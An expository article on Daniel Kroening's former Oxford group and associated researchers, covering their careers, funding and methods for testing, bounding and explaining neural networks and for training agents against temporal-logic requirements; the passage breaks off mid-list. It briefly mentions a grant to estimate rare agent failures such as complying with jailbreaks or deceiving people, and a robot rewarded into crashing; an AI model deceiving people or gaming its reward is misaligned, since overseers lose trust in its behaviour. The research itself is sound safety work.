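# Daniel Kroening's Oxford group and its alumni in neural network verification and testing

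## Who the researchers are and the ideas they share

Daniel Kroening is a computer scientist who has spent his career on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers want such proofs for chips and safety-critical software because testing (running a system on chosen inputs to find faults) cannot show that no faults remain. In the late 2010s Kroening, then a professor at Oxford, and several collaborators began applying verification methods to machine learning. Some of them tested neural networks, calculated bounds on their outputs and looked for explanations of their decisions. Others trained software agents to meet requirements written in formal logic. Later work used neural networks as proofs that ordinary hardware and software behave correctly.

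Youcheng Sun, Xiaowei Huang, Wenjie Ruan, Hosein Hasanbeig and Mirco Giacobbe all took part in this work, but they are alumni of Kroening's group only in a loose sense. One was his doctoral student, and two did their first work on neural networks with a different Oxford professor.

### Kroening and his collaborators

Kroening took his doctorate at Saarland University in 2001. On his Oxford page, he lists his interest as automated reasoning about large hardware and software systems, particularly C or C++ programs and multithreaded programs. His professorship ran from 2008 to 2020, according to Magdalen College, Oxford (*Professor Daniel Kroening*). He then moved to Amazon. According to his FSE 2026 conference profile, he is now a Senior Principal Applied Scientist there and works on the correctness of the Neuron Compiler, which translates machine learning models into instructions for Amazon's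 own AI chips. An error in such a compiler could make a model compute something other than what its developers trained it to compute. The job is close to his original field because the compiler is a conventional program, even though it translates neural networks.

Hasanbeig has the clearest tie to Kroening. His Microsoft page names Alessandro Abate and Kroening as the supervisors of his Oxford doctorate, which he completed in 2020. With them he developed logically-constrained reinforcement learning, a way to train agents against a formal requirement. He is now a senior researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. His work began to shift toward language models in 2023, when, according to his own publication list, he co-wrote CogEval, an evaluation of planning in large language models, and ALLURE, a method for auditing language models that grade text. He also published two more papers on reinforcement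 learning with Kroening and Abate in 2024.

The University of Oxford's page *Youcheng Sun* lists Sun as a researcher who left on 31 May 2019 but names no group or supervisor. The evidence linking him to Kroening is their joint papers, including Sun, Huang and colleagues' *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which the UK Ministry of Defence partly sponsored, and Sun, Wu and colleagues' *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Sun also had experience with conventional safety-critical code. The page *Youcheng Sun* from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi credits him with leading source code testing and verification for two British airborne software projects. After Oxford, he held faculty posts at Queen's University Belfast and the University of Manchester, and he is now an assistant professor at MBZUAI.

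Huang and Ruan came to the subject through Marta Kwiatkowska, a specialist in the verification of probabilistic systems. The University of Oxford's *Hardware Verification* lists her appointment separately from Kroening's. Huang was working in Oxford's computer science department when he, Kwiatkowska and two colleagues published one of the first methods for verifying neural networks in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). Kroening was not a co-author. A grant on mobile autonomy from EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences, funded the work. By 2018 Huang had moved to the University of Liverpool, which is his affiliation on the testing papers he wrote with Sun and Kroening.

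Ruan was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford from 2017 to 2019. His Oxford page lists him on an EPSRC project called "Mobile Robotics: Enabling a Pervasive Technology of the Future", which has no obvious connection to Kroening. He wrote his main verification paper of the period, *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), with Huang and Kwiatkowska, not Kroening, although he and Kroening both co-wrote the concolic testing paper. Ruan writes that he next became a lecturer at Lancaster University. His doctoral student Tianle Zhang listed Ruan's Trustworthy AI Lab at Exeter on an earlier web page and at Liverpool on a later one. The move to Liverpool put Ruan at the same university as Huang again. By then the two had written a textbook, *Machine Learning Safety* (2023), with Gaojie Jin.

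Giacobbe came to Oxford from Austria, where he received his doctorate from the Institute of Science and Technology in 2019. His Oxford page lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in two groups, System Verification and Control and Verification, with no named supervisor. He and Kroening continued to work together after both had left Oxford. Giacobbe's homepage lists joint papers from 2022 and 2024 on neural certificates, which are trained networks that serve as checkable proofs about a program or chip design, and another followed in 2025. He is now an associate professor at the University of Birmingham and, according to his Manifund profile, chief executive of Zeroth Research, a Birmingham non-profit that builds tools for generating and checking such proofs.

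### Current programmes

Huang and Giacobbe hold the largest current programmes for which figures are public. On his University of Liverpool page, Huang states his laboratory's mission: "every AI system deployed in a safety-critical setting should come with a certification ..." On the same page, he calls formal verification the gold standard but adds that it does not scale to production networks, and he describes statistical guarantees as the practical sweet spot. So a certificate for a large model would probably bound the chance of failure rather than rule it out.

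His biggest project is RobustifAI, a €9.3 million programme under the EU's Horizon Europe scheme that runs from 2025 to 2028. Liverpool coordinates 18 partners in 11 countries, including Siemens, Thales and Collins Aerospace. They aim to make generative AI more reliable by combining neural networks with logic, and will test the results on autonomous driving, robots for patient care and cybersecurity operations. Huang also has a grant from the Alignment Project, a funding scheme led by the UK AI Security Institute, but does not state the amount. The grant pays for algorithms that estimate how often AI agents fail in rare ways, such as complying with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) or deceiving people. Ordinary testing handles such failures badly because a thousand test runs will almost certainly miss misbehaviour that occurs once in a million runs.

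Giacobbe's money comes largely from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. Its Safeguarded AI programme, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* puts the ambition, would use AI to expand the speed and scope of mathematical modelling and formal verification. The University of Birmingham lists four ARIA projects with Giacobbe's name on them:

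| Project | Giacobbe's role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | Principal investigator | September 2024 to September 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI TA3, with AstraZeneca | Co-investigator | January 2025 to April 2026 |
| Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification | Co-investigator | April 2025 to September 2026 |
| Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification | Principal investigator | September 2025 to February 2027 |

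Going by these dates, only the hardware project is still running. Birmingham gives no funding amounts. Zeroth Research's Manifund appeal, *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, reports £1,168,007 from ARIA but does not divide it by project. The appeal also says that payments on two existing grants were in arrears and that the organisation needed a cash float to pay salaries on time.

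### One small network

Most of the ideas these researchers share fit into a network small enough to work out by hand. The weights below come from an example by Sun and colleagues. The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and passes them to three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−2x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. It leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. The next layer combines the three results:

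A = 2h₁ − 7h₂ + h₃

B = 3h₁ + 6h₂ − 5h₃

C = −h₁ + 4h₂ + 9h₃

The original example has one more layer after this. If we leave it out, we can treat A, B and C as scores for three labels and pick the label with the highest score. For the input (0.1, 0.5), the hidden units are 0.9, 0 and 0.4, and the scores are 2.2, 0.7 and 2.7, so the network's output is label C. Networks in practical use work the same way but are vastly larger, and their weights are set by a training procedure. Huang and colleagues point out that even a small network for recognising handwritten digits has over 60,000 weights.

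If x₁ rises from 0.1 to 0.13 and x₂ stays the same, the score for A becomes 2.41 and the score for C becomes 2.31, so the answer changes to A. Suppose x₁ and x₂ were the brightness of two pixels and C was the right answer. A person would see no difference between the two pictures, so C would still be right. The changed input would then be an adversarial example, which is an input changed so slightly that its correct label stays the same, but which the network misclassifies. A network is robust around an input if such small changes do not alter its answer.

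Huang and colleagues have the user decide how small a "small" change to an input is by specifying a region around it, on the assumption that every point in the region should have the same label. They settle for this local requirement because image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense. Ideally a classifier would agree with human perception, but nobody can write that as a formula. A proof of robustness therefore covers only the chosen region around the chosen input, and the network may still misclassify other images.

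In a square region that allows each input to move by up to 0.03, a tester might try lowering x₁ by 0.03, then raising x₂ by 0.03, then lowering x₂ by 0.03, and would get the answer C every time. The fault appears only towards the side where x₁ is larger and occupies about 9% of the square, so ten random tests would miss it roughly 40% of the time. A cleverer search would find it sooner, but failing to find a fault proves little. Ruan and colleagues make this point about the usual methods for generating adversarial examples, which can find them efficiently but cannot conclude that none exist.

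Verification treats the whole square at once. Everywhere inside it, h₁ and h₃ are positive and h₂ is zero, so the network reduces to simple formulas: C beats A by 5x₂ − 20x₁ and B by 10x₂ − 30x₁. If we shrink the square so that each input can move by only 0.01, C's lead is smallest at the corner (0.11, 0.49), where it still beats A by 0.25 and B by 1.6. These two subtractions prove robustness for the infinitely many inputs in the smaller square. The proof fails once the inputs can move by 0.02, because A and C tie at the corner (0.12, 0.48).

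The calculation was easy because no hidden unit switched on or off inside the square. In general, each ReLU unit can be on or off, and each combination of these states gives a different set of formulas. Three units allow at most eight combinations, while 300 allow up to 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers use a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical or arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. For robustness, the conditions are the network's equations, the limits of the region, and the requirement that some wrong label score at least as high as the right one. Any values the solver finds are an adversarial example (or a tie). If it proves that none exist, the network is robust in that region.

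Huang and colleagues used a general-purpose solver called Z3 and made the search finite by dividing the region into discrete steps. Solvers can rule out many combinations without checking each one, but the number of combinations eventually grows too large for them. Ruan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that methods of this type worked only on networks with a few hundred hidden neurons. In the same year, Sun and colleagues introduced concolic testing for neural networks, which relies less on the solver because it alternates between running the network on actual inputs and solving for new ones.

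### Requirements over time

Robustness concerns one answer to one input. An agent that acts in the world needs a different sort of requirement, because its choices lead on to further choices. Consider a cleaning robot whose owner wants it never to fall down the stairs and to keep going back to its charger. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for requirements of this kind. Its main ingredients are "always", which logicians write as G, and "eventually", which they write as F. The owner's wish becomes

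G ¬stairs ∧ G F charger

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The second half reads "always, eventually, charger": at every moment, another visit to the charger still lies ahead. F charger alone would be too weak, since a single visit would satisfy it for good.

One fall shows that the robot has broken the first half of the requirement, but no finite period of watching can settle the second, because a robot that has stayed away from its charger for a week might still go back tomorrow. A program that checks the requirement therefore needs a rule for judging endless runs. A Büchi automaton provides one: it is a finite-state machine that accepts an endless run if certain states recur forever. Three states are enough for the robot: "charging", "away" and "fallen". At each step the machine moves to "charging" if the robot is at the charger and to "away" if it is somewhere else on the same floor.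 If the robot falls, the machine moves to "fallen" and stays there. The machine accepts a run if "charging" occurs infinitely often, which is possible only if the robot never falls.

The automaton is only used to check runs, so researchers model the robot's movement, its surroundings and chance with a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions lead to new states with fixed probabilities. The states could be the robot's possible positions, and the actions its possible moves. For example, the robot might have two routes to the charger, a short one past the top of the stairs with a 1% risk of a fall on each trip, and a longer, safe one through the kitchen.

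A robot that always takes the short way, by the stairs, has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. If it runs forever, its chance of meeting the requirement is zero, while a robot that always goes through the kitchen is certain to meet it. But a robot rewarded only for reaching the charger quickly may well learn to prefer the stairs. Hasanbeig's doctoral work with Abate and Kroening was about how to train an agent to satisfy the whole formula when the agent does not know the probabilities in advance.

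## Testing, bounding and explaining neural networks

### Adapting an aviation standard

Engineers who test ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that has never run has not been tested. This measure is of little use for a neural network, whose code mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up. A single input may run every line of that code, and any faults are likely to lie in the weights.

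Researchers therefore needed a different coverage criterion, a rule for which parts or behaviours of a system a set of tests must exercise. The simplest is neuron coverage, which Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore. It requires every neuron (hidden unit) to switch on in at least one test. Sun and colleagues considered this too weak, since a handful of training images can achieve 100% neuron coverage. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, they turned to modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and aviation guidance prescribes for the most critical airborne software.

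MC/DC applies to decisions that depend on several conditions. Their example is "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. If b is not 0 and c is not 4, the decision is true exactly when a > 3, so two tests are enough to show that the first condition matters. Four tests cover all three conditions, although the conditions can combine in eight ways.

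In the version for networks, a neuron in one layer serves as the condition and a neuron in the next layer serves as the decision. Sign-sign coverage, the closest of the four new criteria to MC/DC, requires two inputs for each such pair. Between the two inputs, both neurons in the pair must switch on or off, and no other neuron in the first neuron's layer may switch. The other three criteria also count large changes in a neuron's value, and the tester defines "large".

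The small network from the previous section shows how this works. When the input changes from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1), h₁ switches off, h₂ stays on (a unit at exactly zero counts as on) and h₃ stays off. A, which is a hidden unit in the original example, falls from 0.8 to −14 and switches off, so the pair h₁ and A is covered. But h₂ has risen from 0 to 2, which accounts for 14 of the 14.8 points that A lost. If h₂ had remained at 0, A would have fallen only to 0 and stayed on. Under the criterion, the two inputs still count as evidence that h₁ affects A independently.

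Sun and colleagues tried the criteria on ten networks for recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The networks had between 152 and 378 hidden neurons and were at least 97% accurate. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. For VGG16, a much larger image classifier, they replaced the constraint solver with a faster search that isn't guaranteed to find a suitable input. They also grouped neurons and sampled 2,000 pairs of groups. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial examples. The search can therefore find faults in a large network, but a sample of 2,000 pairs gives little evidence of how thoroughly the tests covered it.

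### The concolic testing loop

Sun and colleagues built DeepConcolic, a concolic testing tool that automatically searches for inputs satisfying a test criterion. It alternates between running the network and solving for new inputs.

For neuron coverage, the tool can start from a single image and a list of neurons to switch on. It runs the inputs it already has and picks the neuron that one of them comes closest to switching on, after adjusting for differences in the size of values between layers. A solver then looks for a new input that switches this neuron on while keeping every neuron in earlier layers on or off, as it was for the old input. Fixing those neurons reduces the network to linear formulas, so the solver can quickly find the input nearest to the old one that satisfies them.

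Suppose we start from (0.1, 0.5) in the small network and want to switch on h₂. Its value before the ReLU is −2x₂, which is −1 here, so the solver lowers x₂ to 0 and returns (0.1, 0). The tool then checks whether the new input is close enough to one whose correct label is known. If so, the tool adds the input to the test set and moves on to the next unmet requirement. If not, it keeps trying until it reaches its limit for that requirement.

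DeepConcolic checks for misclassifications only after the loop has ended. It compares the network's answer on each new input with its answer on the nearest correctly labelled one. If the answers differ and the two inputs are close enough, the new input counts as an adversarial example. In the main experiments, the limit was either a change of 0.3 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, or 100 changed pixels. The step from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.1, 0) would exceed the first limit because it changes one value by 0.5.

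DeepConcolic reached about 96% to 98% neuron coverage on an MNIST network, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 85% or 99%, depending on how it measured the distance between images, while DeepXplore reached 78% to 83%. DeepConcolic was much slower than DeepXplore, which finished in seconds. Some of the adversarial changes it found were the smallest possible, altering brightness by one level out of 255 or changing a single pixel.

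The table gives the share of tests that were adversarial examples when the limit applied to how much each pixel changed. Boundary coverage, the third criterion, requires tests to push neuron activations beyond set upper and lower bounds.

| Criterion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% |

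Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage, but it did worse at exposing faults on both sets of images. The comparison is rough, because the sign-sign and boundary tests started from 1,000 images and covered only some of the neurons. Even so, the results give little reason to think a stricter criterion is a better guide to faults.

### The dispute over coverage

Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that results credited to coverage came from the search for adversarial inputs. They found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that such criteria define, whereas natural images were sparse. A program that searches for adversarial inputs will therefore tend to find them whether or not it also raises coverage. This may apply to DeepConcolic, whose solver prefers new inputs very close to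 old ones.

In a later, larger experiment, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered two standard attack algorithms to also activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of successful attacks were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

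I would not read the negative correlations as proof that coverage does harm.

The altered algorithms optimized for two goals at once. As the researchers gave more weight to activating neurons, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some of that drop may come from competition between the goals. The experiment also tested only neuron coverage, not the criteria based on MC/DC.

Defenders of coverage make a fairly modest case. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which Huang co-wrote, concedes that it is arguable whether coverage ensures correctness, but says high coverage can increase users' confidence in the results. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 journal version of the MC/DC work, Sun, Huang and colleagues reported a correlation with functional coverage in addition to the evidence from adversarial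 examples. Yan et al. (2020) found that structural criteria complement those that measure other aspects of a network's behaviour. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also makes the practical argument that certification procedures are more likely to adopt criteria that resemble the ones engineers already use. That may be true, but being familiar to regulators does not make a criterion better at finding faults.

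Newer criteria also have problems. NLC, for example, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that extra tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed counting only the tests that raise the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found that a different order could lower it by up to 10.42%.

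The most recent study, *Antidote or Placebo?* by Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), examines seven coverage criteria for language models. It leaves out sign-sign coverage because the computation required grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered inputs that the model still classified correctly or 5,000 that it now misclassified. On average, the misclassified inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the correctly classified ones. Coverage was a better measure of variety. It tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they represented the categories in 30. Low coverage may therefore be a useful warning that a test set is too narrow, but a high score is weak evidence that the tests would have found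 the faults.

### Bounding a network's output

In a 2018 paper on reachability analysis, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska went beyond testing by calculating the lowest and highest values a network's output can take over a whole region of inputs. Their method needs a limit, known as a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

Suppose a function f of one input has a slope never steeper than 2, with f(0) = 1 and f(0.5) = 0.8. Then f can fall no faster than the line 1 − 2x going right from 0, or the line 0.8 − 2(0.5 − x) going left from 0.5. The two lines meet at x = 0.3, where both equal 0.4, so evaluating f at only these two points is enough to show that it cannot drop below 0.4 between them.

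The algorithm next evaluates f at 0.3, where the bound is lowest. If f is 0.7 there, the same calculation on each side of 0.3 raises the bound to 0.55. The minimum then lies between 0.55 and 0.7, and further steps narrow the gap until it is as small as the user wants. To prove robustness, the user can define f as the right label's score minus a wrong label's score. If f stays above zero throughout the region, the network never assigns that wrong label there.

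Setting the slope limit too high keeps the proof valid but weakens the bound. With a limit of 4 instead of 2, the first step would show only that f stays above −0.1. The proof is invalid if the limit is too low, which can easily happen when the limit is estimated by sampling. In one of Sun and colleagues' concolic experiments, a million random pairs of inputs around an MNIST image revealed no slope steeper than 3.23, while a directed search found slopes of up to 10.38.

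This method only needs to run the network, so extra neurons slow each evaluation but do not multiply the number of cases, as they can for a constraint solver. The main difficulty is the number of inputs, because each step of the search over one input requires a full search over the next. If one search takes 10 evaluations, two inputs take 100 and ten take 10 billion. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the method is practical only when a few pixels or other features can vary.

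Huang now presents the search for exact proofs as the first stage of a longer programme. In the second stage, according to his University of Liverpool page, his group worked on PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit how much worse a network is likely to do on new data than on its training data. He says these bounds remain loose for large models. The third stage is statistical guarantees. In the slides for *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, he gives a reason for the change besides scale: verification can deal only with deterministic quantities, while most problems in machine learning are statistical.

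Randomised smoothing, one of the statistical methods, adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can overturn it. This guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the program tries only a sample of the noise, and it covers the majority vote, not the original network's own answer.

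Another method is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each example, the developer scores how badly the model does on the right answer, then finds a threshold that 901 of the scores fall at or below. For a new example from the same source, the set of all answers with scores at or below the threshold will contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Huang's page describes both methods as giving certificates for each input, but the standard conformal guarantee is an average over many inputs. It can fail on a particular kind of input, or when the data change.

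A 2025 paper from his group, *Risk Controlled Image Retrieval*, applied this approach to systems that search for pictures similar to a given one. Its method returns a set of pictures that contains a true match with a probability chosen in advance. The group also still works on exact guarantees, and in the same year it published a way to repair a network with patches that provably make it robust around particular inputs.

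### Explaining a decision

In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Statistical Fault Localization* (2020), Sun, Chockler, Huang and Kroening addressed how to show which parts of a picture led to a network's answer, which a bound on the network's output does not reveal. Hana Chockler, a computer scientist at King's College London, works on the theory of causes and explanations.

Programmers use fault localisation to find the line of code behind a bug. They run many tests and record which lines each test runs and whether it passes. Lines that run mostly in failed tests are the most likely to contain the bug. The researchers' tool, DeepCover, applies this method to image classifiers, with pixels in place of lines. It makes many copies of an image, masks different parts of each and records whether the classifier still gives the original label. A pixel ranks highly if it tends to be visible when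 the label stays the same and hidden when the label changes.

Suppose that five masked copies keep the label "dog" and five lose it. A pixel on the dog's nose is visible in four of the copies that keep the label and one that loses it. A pixel in the grass is visible in two that keep it and three that lose it. Ochiai, a formula from debugging, divides the number of label-keeping copies that show the pixel by √(all label-keeping copies × all copies that show the pixel). The nose pixel scores 4/√(5 × 5), or 0.8, and the grass pixel scores 2/√(5 × 5), or 0.4.

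DeepCover then starts from a fully masked image and reveals pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives the original label again. The revealed pixels are the explanation. Huang's slides define an explanation as a cause that is sufficient for the outcome, contains nothing irrelevant and is not obvious beforehand. DeepCover's method ensures that the revealed pixels are sufficient, but some may be unnecessary.

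Explanations are hard to grade because people usually don't know which pixels a network relied on. The researchers therefore built a benchmark with known answers by pasting part of a picture of a red panda onto unrelated images, which the classifier then labelled "red panda". DeepCover achieved 76.7% accuracy, 6% better than the next-best tool, Extremal. The benchmark is easy in one respect, because all the evidence in each image is in one place.

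Chockler, Kroening and Sun dealt with a harder case in *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021). When a bus is partly hidden behind a tree, a classifier may be able to recognise it from either visible half. Masking the left half then changes the label only if the right half is already masked, so a simple test that masks the left half alone would miss its importance. Their causal method gives each part of an image a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other parts that must be masked before masking this one changes the label. Each half of the bus gets 1/2. The program divides the parts with the most responsibility into smaller ones, repeats the process with different divisions of the image and combines the results into a ranking of pixels.

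This method gave much more accurate explanations than existing tools for partly hidden objects, and performed about as well as the best of them on ordinary images. Chockler, Kelly, Kroening and Sun developed it further in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024). Their tool, ReX, produced the smallest explanations of any they compared. All these methods rely on how a classifier responds to masked images, which look unlike its training images, so the choice of mask can affect which pixels appear to matter.

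## Training agents to satisfy a logical specification

Testing, bounding and explaining all apply to a network that has already been trained. In 2018 Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening began work on training agents to meet requirements that extend over time, such as the cleaning robot's. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. It is hard to write a rule for setting the rewards that expresses the task.

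*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to carry boxes without hitting anything. Its designer must decide how large the reward for a delivery should be relative to the penalty for a collision. If the penalty is too small, the robot may learn to crash occasionally to work faster. Some tasks need a reward that depends on more than the robot's current position and action. For example, if the robot has to visit a shelf and come back, the right move halfway down the aisle depends on whether it has already been to the shelf.

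In his doctoral thesis, *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig (2020) writes that developers usually check what an agent has learned by statistical testing and have no systematic way to guarantee that it does what they wanted. In logically-constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), the designer writes the requirement in LTL and a program works out the rewards from it. The project page, *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning (LCRL)*, describes the method as compatible with any off-the-shelf learning algorithm, and the researchers have released it as a Python tool.

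### From a formula to a reward

Consider a grid with two rows of three cells. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right corner, and the cell between them is unsafe. The bottom row offers a way round, but its middle cell is slippery. When the agent tries to leave that cell, it has a 10% chance of sliding up into the unsafe one. The requirement "reach the goal and never enter the unsafe cell" is

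F goal ∧ G ¬unsafe

LCRL first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton. Three states are enough here: "searching", "reached" and "failed". The automaton starts in "searching" and moves to "reached" when the agent enters the goal. If the agent enters the unsafe cell, even after reaching the goal, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there. It accepts a run if "reached" occurs infinitely often.

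During training, the program tracks the automaton's state along with the agent's cell, and the agent chooses its action based on both. The automaton's state provides the memory that the warehouse robot lacked. To update the automaton, the program only has to check whether each new cell is the goal, unsafe or neither, so the designer doesn't have to supply the chance of slipping.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that leaves the automaton in "reached", and 0 otherwise. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can now train the agent. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the future reward from each action in each combination of cell and automaton state. Suppose all the entries start at zero and the learning rate, which controls how far each experience moves an estimate, is 0.9. When the agent first steps up from the bottom right corner into the goal, the entry for that move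 rises to 0.9. The next time it gets safely from the slippery cell to that corner, the entry for moving right rises to 0.81, because the corner now has a move with an entry of 0.9. Over many attempts, the values spread back to the start.

An agent that has to keep visiting both A and B could stay at A and collect rewards forever, so the program stops rewarding visits to A until the agent has been to B. Other formulas, such as "eventually stay in A forever, or eventually stay in B forever", require a guess about which half will come true. LCRL's automata confine such guesses to one stage, and the program turns each guess into an extra action for the agent to learn.

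These automata can also be much smaller than the deterministic ones that earlier methods used. On a 5-by-5 grid, LCRL needed three automaton states instead of six and found the same routes in 50 iterations instead of 600.

### The guarantee and the discount

In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) proved that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, provided the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, is close enough to 1.

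The theorem is about the best policy, which the agent still has to find. Q-learning will find it in the long run if the environment has finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate meets certain conditions. This assurance doesn't extend to neural networks, for which Hasanbeig and colleagues note that convergence guarantees "are not well developed". In a preprint of the same title, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) had already limited their guarantee to finite environments. The guarantee also doesn't cover safety during training, when the agent may enter the unsafe cell many times.

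The usual kind of discount would undermine the theorem. Suppose each step multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.9. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.8 in one step then scores 0.72, while a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9 in twenty steps scores about 0.11. The agent would learn the less reliable plan because it is faster.

The journal paper avoids this by applying the discount only at steps that bring a reward, so steps without one don't lower the score, however many there are. Once a plan has succeeded, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The less reliable plan therefore scores 8 and the more reliable one scores 9. In the grid, the start has a value of 9. Multiplying this by 0.1 gives 0.9, the agent's chance of getting past the slippery cell. LCRL estimates the probability of success in the same way.

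Because this kind of discount doesn't penalise delay, bumping into a wall and then setting off is worth as much as setting off at once. An agent that always chose the wall would never reach the goal. Under the paper's definition of an optimal policy, the agent chooses at random among equally good actions, so it eventually sets off.

The discount factor must still be close to 1 because a run can collect rewards for some time and then fail. Suppose the cleaning robot from the first section has to leave its charger after every visit and earns a reward each time it returns. If it always passes the stairs, with a 1% risk of a fall on each trip, it is certain to fall eventually. It could instead cross the landing once, with a 20% risk of a fall, and stay on the far side, which has another charger and where every trip is safe. Crossing gives it an 80% chance of meeting the requirement forever.

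With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the stairs are worth about 9.1 and crossing is worth 8. With 0.99, the figures are about 50 and 80, and the agent learns to cross. But if the risk on the stairs were only 0.1% per trip, the stairs would be worth about 91 even with 0.99, and the agent would learn to take them. How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on probabilities that the agent does not know. The published experiments used values from 0.9 to 0.99.

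In one group of experiments, the agent had to cross simulated frozen lakes where moves had partly random outcomes. Hasanbeig and colleagues compared LCRL's estimates of the highest achievable probability of success with the values that the program PRISM calculated from a full model of the environment. The LCRL figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Lake | Task | LCRL | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
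| 1,600 states | Reach one region | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| 400 states | Visit four regions in order, avoiding unsafe ones | 0.735 | 0.972 |
| 1,600 states | Visit four regions in order, avoiding unsafe ones | 0.947 | 0.947 |

The poor result in the middle row came after 7,000 training episodes and had a standard error of 0.235, so the runs differed widely. A long-run guarantee does not rule out large errors when training stops.

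The other experiment used a version of Pacman with about 4.25 million states. The agent had to eat two pieces of food, in either order, without being caught by a ghost, and it started from a deliberately awkward position. After 180,000 episodes and about 60 hours of computing, LCRL estimated the agent's chance of success at 0.28. Q-learning without the automaton never found a policy that worked. PRISM ran out of time on this problem, so there is no exact optimum to compare with 0.28.

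### What a finite number of samples can prove

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, for most LTL requirements, there is no general way to know in advance how much training is enough.

Their argument uses two environments that look identical at first. In each, an agent is in a room with two buttons. One button has a small probability p of opening the way to the goal, and the other has the same probability of dropping the agent into a pit for good. Otherwise nothing happens. The second environment swaps the buttons. The agent can practise as often as it likes, but until one of the buttons does something, it can only guess which is which.

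To be 90% sure of choosing correctly, the agent needs at least 16 tries if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of tries fixed in advance is certain to be enough.

Yang and colleagues used a standard called "probably approximately correct", which requires an algorithm to come within any chosen margin of the best policy, with any chosen level of confidence, after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the environment's probabilities. They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard for an LTL formula only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the unsafe cell" do not. When they tested several existing algorithms, though not LCRL, the number of samples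 needed rose steeply as p fell.

This does not contradict the 2023 theorem, which sets no limit on training time. Yang and colleagues group LCRL's early work with methods that learn a relaxed version of the formula. The relaxed version approaches the original as a setting such as the discount factor nears its limit. They conjecture that an agent can learn the relaxed version from a finite number of samples. But the best policy for a relaxed version can be useless for the original, as in the example of the robot on the stairs.

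Several extra assumptions make a guarantee possible:

- The requirement has a deadline, so that a fixed number of steps settles it.
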